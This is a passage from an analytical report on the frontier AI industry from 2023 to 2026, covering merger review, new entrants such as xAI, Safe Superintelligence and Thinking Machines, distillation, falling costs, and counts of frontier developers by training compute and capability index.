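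| Aleph Alpha's change of strategy, 2024 | 1, or 0 on a strict test | No merger to review |
| Microsoft and Mistral, 2024 | 0 | No jurisdiction in the UK |
| Microsoft and OpenAI, to 2025 | 0 | No jurisdiction in the UK |

The CMA cleared the Inflection deal because customers had many alternatives to Pi. They would have had just as many if Inflection had been training the world's most capable model and keeping it private. A developer with no sales or users could escape review altogether under the tests the CMA applied in this case, however advanced its research.

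Authorities also judge deals one at a time. Adept and Character.AI lost their founders to larger companies in the same summer that the CMA was examining Inflection. Each company may have been too weak for its loss to harm competition, but within months their exits together ended several attempts to build frontier models.

### Competition policy and the wish for fewer attempts

Competition authorities want to protect rivalry, which usually means keeping more developers in business. Andreas Mundt, the head of the Bundeskartellamt, said that reviewing acqui-hires helps "to preserve diversity in new digital markets". People who think each additional attempt to build frontier AI adds to the danger of catastrophe have reason to want fewer developers. They might also welcome a merger that slows innovation, which an authority would consider harmful.

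The two aims conflict most over mergers between leading developers. If two of the strongest merged and combined their programmes, they would remove an attempt that was relatively likely to reach the critical level, but they would also remove a major competitor, giving an authority strong grounds to object. The authority would be much more willing to allow the purchase of a weak developer, which might never have made a critical attempt. Merger control on its own therefore tends to permit the consolidation that matters least to the risk argument.

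Rival developers could also slow down together without merging, but agreeing to limit what they develop can break competition law. By October 2026 AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Ferguson had already questioned the sincerity of companies that wanted both more safety regulation and an exemption, as Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported.

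That suspicion is reasonable, because a pact to slow down for safety and a cartel to protect profits could contain the same promises. But the danger may still be real, since a company can profit from a restriction that is also needed. Not all officials have rejected cooperation. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that one senior American official said enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem. The EU antitrust chief argued that competition makes AI less risky.

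## New developers that entered frontier training

As Inflection, Adept and Character.AI gave up frontier training, other developers were starting it. Elon Musk's xAI reached the frontier about two years after its founding, largely by buying an enormous number of chips. Several Chinese companies came within months of the frontier on far smaller budgets. Meta, which had fallen behind by 2025, rebuilt its programme and rejoined the leading group in about a year. Researchers who left OpenAI, Google and Meta raised billions of dollars for their own start-ups, but none of these companies had released a frontier model by December 2026.

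The table shows where the main entrants stood at the start of that month. The first row lists developers that had a model ranked among the best few of its time. Microsoft, whose programme also began in these years, had come close to qualifying with MAI-Base-2.

| Standing | Developers |
|---|---|
| Has trained a frontier model | xAI, Meta |
| Trails the frontier | DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, Alibaba, ByteDance, Xiaomi, Thinking Machines, Reflection AI, Amazon, Nvidia |
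| Has released no model | Safe Superintelligence, AMI Labs, Ineffable Intelligence, Discovery Loop |

### xAI buys its way in

Musk founded xAI in 2023, about five years after OpenAI began training large language models. xAI started with experienced people, since several of its founders came from Google, DeepMind and OpenAI, but it had little hardware. It trained Grok 2 on just 8,000 chips, according to R&D World.

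xAI then took over a disused Electrolux factory in Memphis, Tennessee. In early September 2024 Musk announced that a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, called Colossus, was running there, and that building it had taken 122 days. Fortune (2024) reported that xAI had chosen the site only in June, which would make it about 90 days, so some of the work must have begun earlier. By either reckoning it was very fast. xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute* recalls that the company had heard to expect 24 months. It doubled the cluster to 200,000 chips in another 92 days.

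A system of 100,000 H100s cost about $5 billion to $7 billion in 2024, according to *Musings on AI Companies of 2025-2026* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong. xAI announced two $6 billion funding rounds in 2024. Few founders could have raised so much for a company with so little revenue, and Musk's record at Tesla and SpaceX must have helped.

xAI built Colossus to train Grok 3, which it released in February 2025. Grok 4 followed in July and scored 87 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, in Epoch AI's records. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus had scored 47 per cent in February 2024. This is only one test, but Grok also did well on others, and in August 2026 Grok 4.6 tied for first place on an index of agentic tasks. xAI therefore needed about two years to get from nothing to a competitive model.

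A newcomer would find this hard to repeat. *Musings* estimates that a training system at the frontier of 2026 has 400,000 newer chips and costs $35 billion to $45 billion, about six times as much as in 2024. Even xAI needed SpaceX's money to continue, and Musk has conceded that Grok 4.8 won't match Anthropic's best model. SpaceX now rents some of its computing power to other developers, including one of the start-ups trying to enter frontier training.

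### Safe Superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist and took part in the board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in November 2023. He left in May 2024 and announced Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June, as Hetzner (2024) reported in *Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI after mutinying against Sam Altman*. He founded SSI with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy, and the three promised to build one product, a safe superintelligence, and to release nothing before it.

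SSI raised $1 billion in September 2024 at a valuation of $5 billion, then $2 billion in April 2025 at $32 billion, according to FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* Meta reportedly tried to buy the company that June. SSI refused, but Gross left to join Meta, and Sutskever took over as chief executive.

In July 2026 Nvidia made an investment in SSI that SSI called "substantial." *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) notes that neither company disclosed the amount, while FutureSearch puts it at $5 billion, which would bring SSI's total funding to about $8 billion. SSI said the money would increase its computing power tenfold within a year. It also said, "We reached the point where our research is worth scaling." This suggests its earlier experiments were too small to produce a frontier model.

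SSI had published no model, product or paper by 14 November 2026, according to FutureSearch, although an investor had predicted that it would launch a model in August. It had about 50 employees.

SSI is the hardest entrant to classify because it may not release a model until it has built the system it was founded to build, whereas other developers reveal their progress through releases. Counting frontier developers by their released models therefore leaves SSI out, even though it aims to build the kind of system that would make a critical attempt.

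### Thinking Machines

Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025 with other former OpenAI employees. It raised $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation before releasing anything. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) calls this a record for a first funding round.

The company soon lost several founders. Andrew Tulloch turned down an offer from Meta but later accepted one, according to Contrary Research. In January 2026, Barret Zoph, the chief technology officer, and Luke Metz returned to OpenAI, along with the researcher Sam Schoenholz. OpenAI announced Zoph's return less than an hour after Murati named his successor.

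Thinking Machines already sold Tinker, a tool that customers use to adapt open-weight models, when it released its own model, Inkling, on 15 July 2026. Inkling is a mixture-of-experts model with 975 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active at a time. The company pretrained it from scratch on 45 trillion tokens (words, pieces of words and their equivalents in images, audio and video).

Thinking Machines' Inkling became the strongest open-weight model from an American developer, according to Artificial Analysis's *Thinking Machines has released Inkling, the new leading U.S. open weights model* (2026). But Thinking Machines said Inkling was "not the strongest model available today, closed or open" (Ghaffary, *Murati's Thinking Machines releases first AI model for broad use*, 2026). In October, Inkling scored 25 on Artificial Analysis's general index, where the top five models scored between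 54 and 58, according to FutureSearch.

Thinking Machines has since released smaller models in a second Inkling series. Inkling 2 Small scores about 31 on Artificial Analysis's index, against 46.5 for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model. Artificial Analysis has made the index harder, so these scores are not comparable with October's. Thinking Machines develops large models but trails the frontier by a wide margin. It should have much more computing power from early 2027, when Nvidia is due to begin supplying at least a gigawatt of its newest systems.

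### Reflection AI and the start-ups that reject language models

Misha Laskin, a former DeepMind researcher, co-founded Reflection AI in March 2024. The company has raised about $4.6 billion and grown from roughly 60 people to 230 in a year, according to FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence*. ("Neolab" is an industry nickname for these start-ups.) Reflection rents computing power at SpaceX's Colossus 2 site for about $150 million a month, under a lease that either side can end with 90 days' notice.

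At that rate, Reflection's money would last about two and a half years if it had no other expenses. It released its first open-weight model, Beam 1.0, on 16 October 2026. FutureSearch found that the model ranked tenth among open-weight models, so Reflection also trails.

Yann LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and founded AMI Labs, which raised $1.03 billion in March 2026. LeCun has argued for years that large language models will not lead to human-level AI. AMI Labs works instead on world models, which learn to predict how a situation will develop. By October 2026, it had not released a model or disclosed any large computing contract.

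David Silver, who led reinforcement learning at DeepMind, objects instead to current methods' dependence on human data and wants AI systems to learn from their own experience. He founded Ineffable Intelligence in London in late 2025. The company raised $1.1 billion from investors including Nvidia, Google and a British government fund, but it has not released anything either.

Discovery Loop is the newest of these companies. Fortune (2026) reported that Jeff Dean left Google in August 2026 to found it with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le. They want to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. FutureSearch expects Discovery Loop to use other developers' models at first and thinks the company may never train a leading model of its own.

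FutureSearch, which sells AI-based forecasts, estimated when each start-up would first have a frontier model, meaning one of the top five on a recognised index or one that outside experts judged equally good. The ranges in the table run from the 10th to the 90th percentile of its estimates.

| Start-up | Money raised | Frontier model, median forecast | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | about $8 billion | April 2031 | November 2027 to July 2039 |
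| Reflection AI | about $4.6 billion | October 2031 | June 2028 to never |
| Thinking Machines | more than $2 billion | January 2032 | July 2028 to June 2041 |
| Ineffable Intelligence | $1.1 billion | October 2036 | August 2029 to never |
| Discovery Loop | first round still open | January 2038 | June 2029 to never |
| AMI Labs | about $1 billion | June 2039 | September 2030 to never |

The ranges are so wide that the medians provide little information. The forecast for SSI is especially weak because it is based almost entirely on the company's money and computing power. The threshold for any top-five test also changes over time, since a start-up can pass only by overtaking an established developer.

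FutureSearch concludes that investors in these start-ups must be betting against superintelligence, because OpenAI or Anthropic would otherwise build it long before the start-ups caught up. But investors could also think that a start-up with a new method might not need to catch up on language models, or that a larger company might buy the start-up or hire its staff. FutureSearch itself gives Reflection about a one-in-four chance of such a deal, and Adept's investors roughly recovered their money that way.

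A new method would not guarantee SSI's success either. A participant in a discussion below *Musings* pointed out that rivals quickly reproduced the approach behind o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. If SSI made a similar discovery, competitors with larger computers might make better use of it before SSI could build a large computer of its own.

### Chinese developers

DeepSeek and Moonshot started in 2023. Z.ai grew out of Tsinghua University in 2019. Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, are large internet companies that built frontier programmes alongside their main businesses.

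DeepSeek did the most to show how cheaply a developer could approach the frontier. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of a Chinese hedge fund, owns the company, which had bought chips before the United States tightened its export controls. In December 2024 it released DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters that uses 37 billion for each token. DeepSeek's technical report describes training the model on 2,048 H800 chips, a version of the H100 with slower connections that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. The run used about 2.8 million chip-hours, which comes to $5.6 million at a rental price of $2 an hour.

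DeepSeek saved computation partly through the mixture-of-experts design and partly by doing much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but faster to process. Its engineers also rearranged the work so that the chips could calculate while exchanging data, which reduced the delays caused by the slow connections.

DeepSeek's technical report put the cost of the model's final training run at $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments, but many people took this for the cost of creating the model. If the final run accounted for a tenth of DeepSeek's spending on research computing, the share Denain and Wu estimated for OpenAI in 2024, the total would have been about $56 million before salaries. That is still far less than the billions OpenAI spent that year, though DeepSeek could build on what OpenAI and others had already shown to work.

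Chinese developers have stayed close since then. In April 2026 Artificial Analysis judged Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro comparable in intelligence to leading closed models, at between a sixth and a half of the price. Few people would have considered Xiaomi, best known for phones, a frontier developer two years earlier. By October the leaders had pulled ahead again, and the newest MiMo model scored 46 on the index, below the 54 needed to reach the top five.

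Epoch AI found that Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.3 was six or seven months behind the frontier on tests of hacking ability. The lag may differ for other skills. By this evidence, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, Alibaba and ByteDance trail the frontier by some months.

China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. Alibaba and ByteDance can make up the difference with revenue from cloud computing and advertising. The smaller developers need investors, and they release open weights partly to win users they could not afford to reach through advertising.

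### Distillation

Some of the closeness may come from distillation. A developer writes many questions and tasks, sends them to a stronger "teacher" model and collects the answers. It discards the bad ones, such as programs that fail their tests, and trains its own "student" model to imitate the rest. The student thus benefits from training that somebody else paid for. It still needs pretraining first, because a model that knows very little cannot learn much from a few million good answers.

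The terms of service of OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use outputs to build competing models. In January 2025 OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence of distillation (training on another model's outputs) by DeepSeek. Outsiders have trouble judging such accusations. The internet now contains a lot of chatbot-written text, so a model can pick up another's habits without anyone intending it. Even if a developer collected outputs deliberately, outsiders can't tell from the finished model how much they contributed.

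American developers distil Chinese models too. Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher, describes how Thinking Machines began the later training of its Inkling model with synthetic data from open-weight models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. This did not break Moonshot's terms, because Moonshot had published Kimi K2.5 for others to use. Thinking Machines then spent most of the computation for this stage on reinforcement learning, in which Inkling attempted more than 30 million tasks. Distillation can thus help a new developer begin, but the developer still has expensive work to do afterwards.

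A developer that depends on distilling the leaders' models would fall further behind if OpenAI and Anthropic kept their best models private or stopped outsiders from collecting outputs, though nobody has measured by how much.

### Meta starts again

Meta had been a frontier developer since 2023 and gave away the weights of its Llama models. Llama 4, released in April 2025, disappointed many users and left Meta clearly behind OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

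In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data for AI developers. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta to lead a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. As in Microsoft's deal with Inflection, Meta hired the person it wanted without buying the whole company. But Scale did not train frontier models, so Wang's departure did not end an attempt to build one.

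Meta then hired widely from its rivals, often offering extraordinary pay. Gross from SSI, Tulloch from Thinking Machines and Ruoming Pang from Apple joined. Ghaffary reports that Meta has also started to focus on closed models, which it can charge for.

By August 2026 the head of Artificial Analysis ranked Meta's best released model ahead of Google's, so the restart had brought Meta back into the leading group. Meta's earlier programme had never stopped, so the restart gave an existing frontier attempt new leaders and far more money rather than adding a new one. Meta also took one founder from each of two start-ups that were trying to enter, though both start-ups continued.

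### Amazon and Nvidia

Amazon announced its Nova family of models in December 2024, about five months after it hired Adept's founders. None of its models has led the field. Amazon has less need than Meta to reach the frontier by itself, because it is a major investor in Anthropic and sells computing power to the company. Developing its own models gives Amazon some protection if that relationship deteriorates.

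Nvidia trains open-weight models called Nemotron. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked them below Inkling, which it placed first among American open-weight models. Nemotron helps Nvidia sell chips, because customers have more reason to buy its hardware when software runs well on it.

Nvidia probably affects the number of developers more as an investor. It has invested in SSI, Thinking Machines and Ineffable, all of which use or plan to use its chips. If a few large companies that design their own chips, such as Google, came to dominate AI, Nvidia would have fewer customers and less power over prices, so it has a commercial reason to help new developers stay in business. Although Google is a frontier developer itself, it has also invested in Ineffable and Discovery Loop, and it rents computing power to both, as well as to Thinking Machines.

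### Why the frontier grows dearer while catching up grows cheaper

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the price of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. The price of answering three-quarters of a set of PhD-level science questions correctly fell much faster, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the usual fall at five- to tenfold a year, and cites earlier work that found a 24-fold yearly fall on one mathematics test but only a threefold fall on a harder one.

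Prices fall because chips improve, developers find methods that get more from each operation, and small models become able to do what only large ones could before. The leading developers use the same improvements to build better systems, and they also spend more on them. The cost of a frontier system therefore rises, even though matching last year's frontier becomes cheap. Epoch AI calculates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion upfront, in line with the figure for 2026 in *Musings*.

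A simple calculation shows how far behind a smaller budget leaves a developer. Suppose that the cost of training a model to a given standard falls by the same factor every year. A follower can then match the leader's present model once the cost has fallen to what the follower can afford:

*lag in years = log(leader's budget ÷ follower's budget) ÷ log(yearly fall in cost)*

| Follower's budget | Lag if costs fall 13-fold a year | Lag if costs fall fivefold a year |
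|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the leader's | 6 months | 10 months |
| A tenth | 11 months | 17 months |
| A hundredth | 22 months | 34 months |

A developer with a hundredth of the leader's budget is thus only two or three years behind, which is why so many companies can train respectable models. But if the leader's budget grows fourfold a year, as Anthropic's spending on computing has, a follower with a flat budget falls another six to ten months behind each year. A developer that gets near the frontier with a single large investment can stay there only if its budget keeps growing.

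This calculation's main weakness is that Epoch AI's 13-fold figure measures the prices customers pay to use models, which also depend on profit margins. Training costs probably fall for many of the same reasons, though perhaps more slowly. The table's last column allows for a slower fall.

Z.ai provides a rough check on the calculation. In the first half of 2025 it was spending at a rate of about $620 million a year, a fifteenth or sixteenth of what Anthropic spent. The calculation would put it 13 to 20 months behind, but its best model trailed by only six or seven months on hacking tests. Z.ai may have raised its spending since, and much of Anthropic's money goes on serving customers. Even so, the shorter lag suggests that published research, experienced recruits and perhaps distillation help followers a good deal.

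*Musings* predicted in June 2025 that the cost of computing would become an "increasingly insurmountable" barrier to companies without a strong record in AI. The post named only five companies with both the ambition and the means: Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. This prediction has held up well for the most advanced models. But Microsoft pretrained MAI-Base-2 on 16,000 chips, one twenty-fifth as many as in the post's frontier system for 2026, and came close to a model that OpenAI had launched three months earlier, so approaching the frontier takes much less computing than the post implied.

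Leading developers also do not keep a given advantage for long. GPT-4 led Epoch AI's combined measure of capability for about a year after its release, and the next-longest lead lasted just over three months. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models that can run on a single consumer graphics chip trail the frontier by a year or less. Running such a model is much easier than training it, but a start-up can use it to develop a product or produce training data, and so no longer has to start from nothing.

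### Whether consolidation breeds new entrants

Some people expect that a new developer will eventually replace each one lost to a merger, because researchers who dislike working for the merged or acquiring company will leave and found their own.

Google seems to be the best supporting example. It merged Brain and DeepMind in 2023, and the founders of Reflection, Ineffable and Discovery Loop all came from the merged unit or its predecessors. In August 2026, five days after Dean's departure became public, Nolan described missed deadlines and burnout there.

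But the stated reasons for leaving don't fit the theory well. Dean told students in June about getting "the itch to join a startup in 1999", and GeekWire reported that Dean, at 58, had it again. Dean had also argued for pooling Google's efforts and stayed for more than three years after the merger. Alphabet is a founding investor in Discovery Loop, which would be odd if its founders had left in anger. Other Google employees resigned over an April 2026 agreement that lets the American military use Google's technology, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). They might have objected just as strongly at an independent DeepMind.

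Two of the best-funded start-ups, SSI and Thinking Machines, came out of OpenAI, as Anthropic did in 2021. OpenAI had not merged with anyone. Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* traces both Anthropic's founding and OpenAI's boardroom crisis to disagreements over safety, including how fast to release powerful models. Such disagreements can split any developer. The formation of new start-ups probably depends more on investors' willingness to give a famous researcher a billion dollars than on whether the researcher's employer has recently merged.

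A narrower version of the claim is more convincing. A company that puts all its computing power into one programme has less room for researchers who favour a different approach. LeCun clashed with Meta's leaders over the direction of research and left in the year Meta rebuilt its programme around Wang. Silver's interest in learning without human data also fits poorly with a company that has staked its future on Gemini. If so, consolidation pushes some researchers out. But LeCun and Silver left because they did not want to build larger language models, so their companies are poor replacements for the attempts that mergers ended, though they could still produce a powerful system by another route.

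Many other people who leave AI developers never start a company. Several of Google's leading researchers went to rival developers, including Noam Shazeer, who had earlier founded a start-up and returned to Google when the start-up stopped training frontier models. Gross, Tulloch, Zoph and Metz founded companies but left them for Meta or OpenAI within about a year. Large developers draw people back because they can offer researchers the computing power that start-ups are still trying to raise money for.

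## Counting frontier developers from 2023 to 2026

By most counts, there were more frontier developers in 2026 than at the end of 2023. The number of developers that had trained a model with at least 10^25 arithmetic operations rose from three at the end of 2023 to twelve by mid-2025. The number within 14 points of the leader on a broad index of capability rose from seven at the end of 2023 to ten in August 2026. The count falls only under a threshold that rises with the largest training run, and that is because xAI trained one very large model, not because any developer left.

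These counts treat each company as one attempt. Of the developers counted here, only Google, before its 2023 merger, appears to have run two.

### Developers above a fixed amount of computation

Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 FLOP (ten trillion trillion) to identify models that may pose systemic risks.

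Few developers publish how much computation they use to train a model. Outsiders can calculate it if they know the model's size and the amount of training data, because training takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for every token (two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct it). Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so training took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. For other models, researchers multiply the number of chips by their speed and the length of the run. If they don't know those figures, they can make a rough guess from test scores, since models trained with more computation usually do better.

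By mid-2025, Epoch AI had used all these methods to identify 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP, made by 12 developers. The table lists each developer's earliest model above the threshold and the highest compute estimate for any of its models.

| Developer | Earliest model | Made public | Estimate (10^25 FLOP) | Developer's highest estimate (10^25 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 | 6.4 |
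| Inflection | Inflection-2 | November 2023 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Google | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Z.ai | GLM-4 | January 2024 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Mistral | Mistral Large | February 2024 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 1.6 | 15 |
| Aramco | Metabrain | March 2024 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Nvidia | Nemotron-4 340B | June 2024 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Meta | Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 3.8 | 5.2 |
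| xAI | Grok-2 | August 2024 | 3.0 | 46 |
| ByteDance | Doubao-pro | 2024 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Huawei | Pangu Ultra | April 2025 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

OpenAI, Inflection and Google were the only three frontier developers at the end of 2023. Google had announced Gemini 1.0 Ultra but not yet released it, so counting only developers with released models would give two. The total reached eleven by the end of 2024, and Huawei became the twelfth in April 2025.

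The number of developers that have ever passed a threshold cannot fall, so a count of active developers has to leave out those that stopped. Removing Inflection gives ten at the end of 2024 and eleven in mid-2025. Aramco, the Saudi oil company, is also a doubtful case because it has only one model on the list and no record of competing at the frontier.

At least three more developers have passed 10^25 FLOP since then. Epoch AI tentatively estimates 1.5 × 10^25 for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, from September 2025. The figure for Thinking Machines' Inkling is 1.1 × 10^25, calculated from its 41 billion active parameters and 45 trillion tokens.

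The third is Microsoft, which pretrained MAI-Base-2 on 16,000 GB200 chips for 38 days. Each chip is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). At full speed, using 8-bit numbers, the chips could have performed about 2.6 × 10^26 operations in that time. Training runs usually achieve perhaps 20 to 40 per cent of full speed, so MAI-Base-2 probably took between 5 × 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. That brings the number of active developers above the threshold to at least 14 by late 2026.

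A fixed threshold makes the field look more crowded every year because the largest training runs keep growing. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) found that the compute used in the largest run had been growing about 4.6-fold a year. On that trend, a run near the frontier in 2023 would be about a hundredth the size of the largest in 2026. Passing 10^25 FLOP in 2026 therefore shows that a developer can do what OpenAI did in early 2023, which is far short of building one of the best models of 2026.

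The threshold also misses developers that are close to the frontier. DeepSeek and Moonshot are not among the twelve because they train efficient models with little computation. Epoch AI puts Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, at 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, about a quarter of GPT-4's total, although it is far more capable. DeepSeek's V4 Pro fell just short of the threshold, at 9.7 × 10^24. Z.ai's GLM-4.7, from December 2025, took about a third as much computation as GLM-4, which had put the company above the threshold two years earlier.

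### Which departed developers had reached the threshold

Of the developers that gave up frontier training, only Inflection appears on Epoch AI's list, and it barely qualifies. Inflection reported using exactly 10^25 FLOP for Inflection-2, and said it had trained Inflection-2.5 with 40 per cent of GPT-4's computation. Based on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, that would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold. Epoch AI still assumed at least 10^25 because Inflection-2.5 did better than Inflection-2 on many tests.

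Epoch AI describes 01.AI's last large model, Yi-Lightning, as just under the threshold. Adept, Character.AI, Aleph Alpha, Baichuan and Apple have no model on the list.

Google's merger of Brain and DeepMind also did not remove a developer from this count, because neither had a model on the list before the merger in April 2023. The merged unit's first listed model came eight months later.

Most of these companies could have afforded one such run. An H100 running at 40 per cent of its peak 16-bit speed performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, the run would cost about $14 million, a small fraction of what Adept had raised. Experiments and the next, larger model would have cost far more.

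### A threshold that rises with the frontier

Raising the threshold fivefold, to 5 × 10^25 FLOP, leaves five of the twelve developers: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. At 10^26 FLOP, only xAI and Anthropic remain, and Epoch AI calls its estimate for Anthropic speculative.

Meta is among the five only because of Llama 4 Behemoth, which it never released and which Epoch AI estimated at 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP while it was still in training. Meta's largest released model on the list, Llama 3.1-405B, is below the threshold, so counting only released models leaves four developers. Google qualifies at exactly 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP through Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which was more than a year old by then. Google probably used more computation for later models, but Epoch AI had too little information to estimate it. Eight of the 33 models have no numerical estimate, but all eight are from Google or OpenAI, which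 are already among the five, so estimates for them would not change the count.

A more systematic way to raise the threshold is to set it at a tenth of the largest known run, a test Epoch AI uses for models. At the end of 2024 the largest run on the list was still Gemini 1.0 Ultra's, so any developer with a run of at least 5 × 10^24 FLOP would qualify. That includes all ten active developers then on the list and probably some others. In February 2025 xAI released Grok 3, which Epoch AI estimates took 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP to train, about nine times as much as Gemini 1.0 Ultra. This raised the threshold to 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP and reduced the count to five.

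No developer closed during those months because of Grok 3, and most of those below the new threshold continued to train models. The run also did not put xAI far ahead in capability. This measure therefore depends as much on the size of the largest run as on the number of developers competing. A small group near the top is normal for the field. Epoch AI found that the number of notable models within a tenth of the largest run had grown by about 11 per cent a year since 2010, with a median of three in any one year.

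### How far the compute estimates may be wrong

Epoch AI tested its method of estimating computation from test scores on models whose computation it already knew. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.1 to 5. For example, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold, but the method gave 1.5 × 10^25, which is above it.

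Several developers are close enough to 10^25 FLOP that small errors in the compute estimates could change the count. If the threshold were 25 per cent higher, Inflection, Aramco and Huawei would drop out, leaving nine developers, none of which has stopped frontier training. Epoch AI also found 22 further models that it believes are below 10^25 FLOP but could not confidently exclude. Some are from developers not on the list, so the count of twelve could be too low.

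In December 2026 Kaplan wrote that public estimates of Claude models' training compute had typically been too high. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, added that many took far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The compute total includes both pretraining and reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong discussion in which one participant noted that Anthropic's largest models could have taken more, since the statement covers only "most" models.

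Anthropic had made a similar correction before, when it contacted a writer to say that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Willison (2025) quoted the writer's account in March 2025.

Kaplan's statement does not cast doubt on Anthropic's place above 10^25 FLOP. For Anthropic to fall below that threshold, Epoch AI's estimate for Claude Opus 4 would have to be 15 times too high, and its estimates for four other Claude models would also have to be wrong. Anthropic's place above 5 × 10^25 FLOP is less certain. It would fall below that threshold if the estimate for Opus 4 were more than three times too high and the estimate for Sonnet 4, which is exactly 5 × 10^25, were even slightly too high. That would leave four developers above the threshold, or three if only released models count.

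The larger problem with defining frontier developers by the size of their training runs is that a compute threshold high enough to exclude followers could also exclude some leaders. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms. Anthropic trained frontier models in 2026 with less than a quarter of the computation that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 3, a model from early 2025.

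Totals in FLOP also don't show what kind of training a developer did. Epoch AI estimated that the reasoning training behind OpenAI's o1 probably took less than a tenth of the computation used to pretrain GPT-4o. This training made o1 much better at difficult problems but would barely change the total.

### Developers within a year of the most capable model

Test scores measure closeness to the frontier more directly. No single test works for the whole period, because every 2023 model would have scored near zero on a test hard enough for 2026 models. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) solves this by combining many tests on one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) set out the approach, which does not use models' release dates or how much computation developers used.

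The index borrows a technique from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes giving each model a capability and each test a difficulty. Tests also differ in slope, meaning how sharply scores rise with capability. The expected score is:

*expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))*

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50 per cent. Epoch AI finds the capability and difficulty values that best fit all the scores, so models can be compared even if they were given different tests. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

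According to Epoch AI, the top score on its capabilities index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a developer within 14 points of the top is about a year behind or less. When the index launched, 5 points roughly matched a doubling in the length of task that models could complete, as measured by the non-profit METR. At that rate, a model 14 points behind could complete tasks only about a seventh as long as the top model could.

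The table gives the best score each developer had reached by each date, using Epoch AI's data from 1 September 2026. Scores in brackets are more than 14 points below the leader's.

| Developer | End of 2023 | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 126.2 | 142.7 | 155.1 | 161.7 |
| Anthropic | 121.1 | 134.3 | 150.0 | 162.5 |
| Google | 116.9 | 135.2 | 153.1 | 157.1 |
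| Alibaba | 112.6 | 129.1 | 144.8 | 156.4 |
| Meta | 113.6 | 129.0 | (133.0) | 155.2 |
| Mistral | 118.0 | 128.8 | (135.3) | (142.5) |
| 01.AI | 117.0 | – | – | – |
| DeepSeek | (95.6) | 133.1 | 146.5 | 155.2 |
| xAI | – | 130.8 | 146.9 | 156.2 |
| Microsoft | (107.4) | 131.0 | (131.0) | – |
| Moonshot | – | – | 146.1 | 157.3 |
| Z.ai | – | – | 143.9 | 152.0 |
| Thinking Machines | – | – | – | 150.2 |
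| **Score needed** | 112.2 | 128.7 | 141.1 | 148.5 |
| **Developers that qualify** | 7 | 9 | 8 | 10 |

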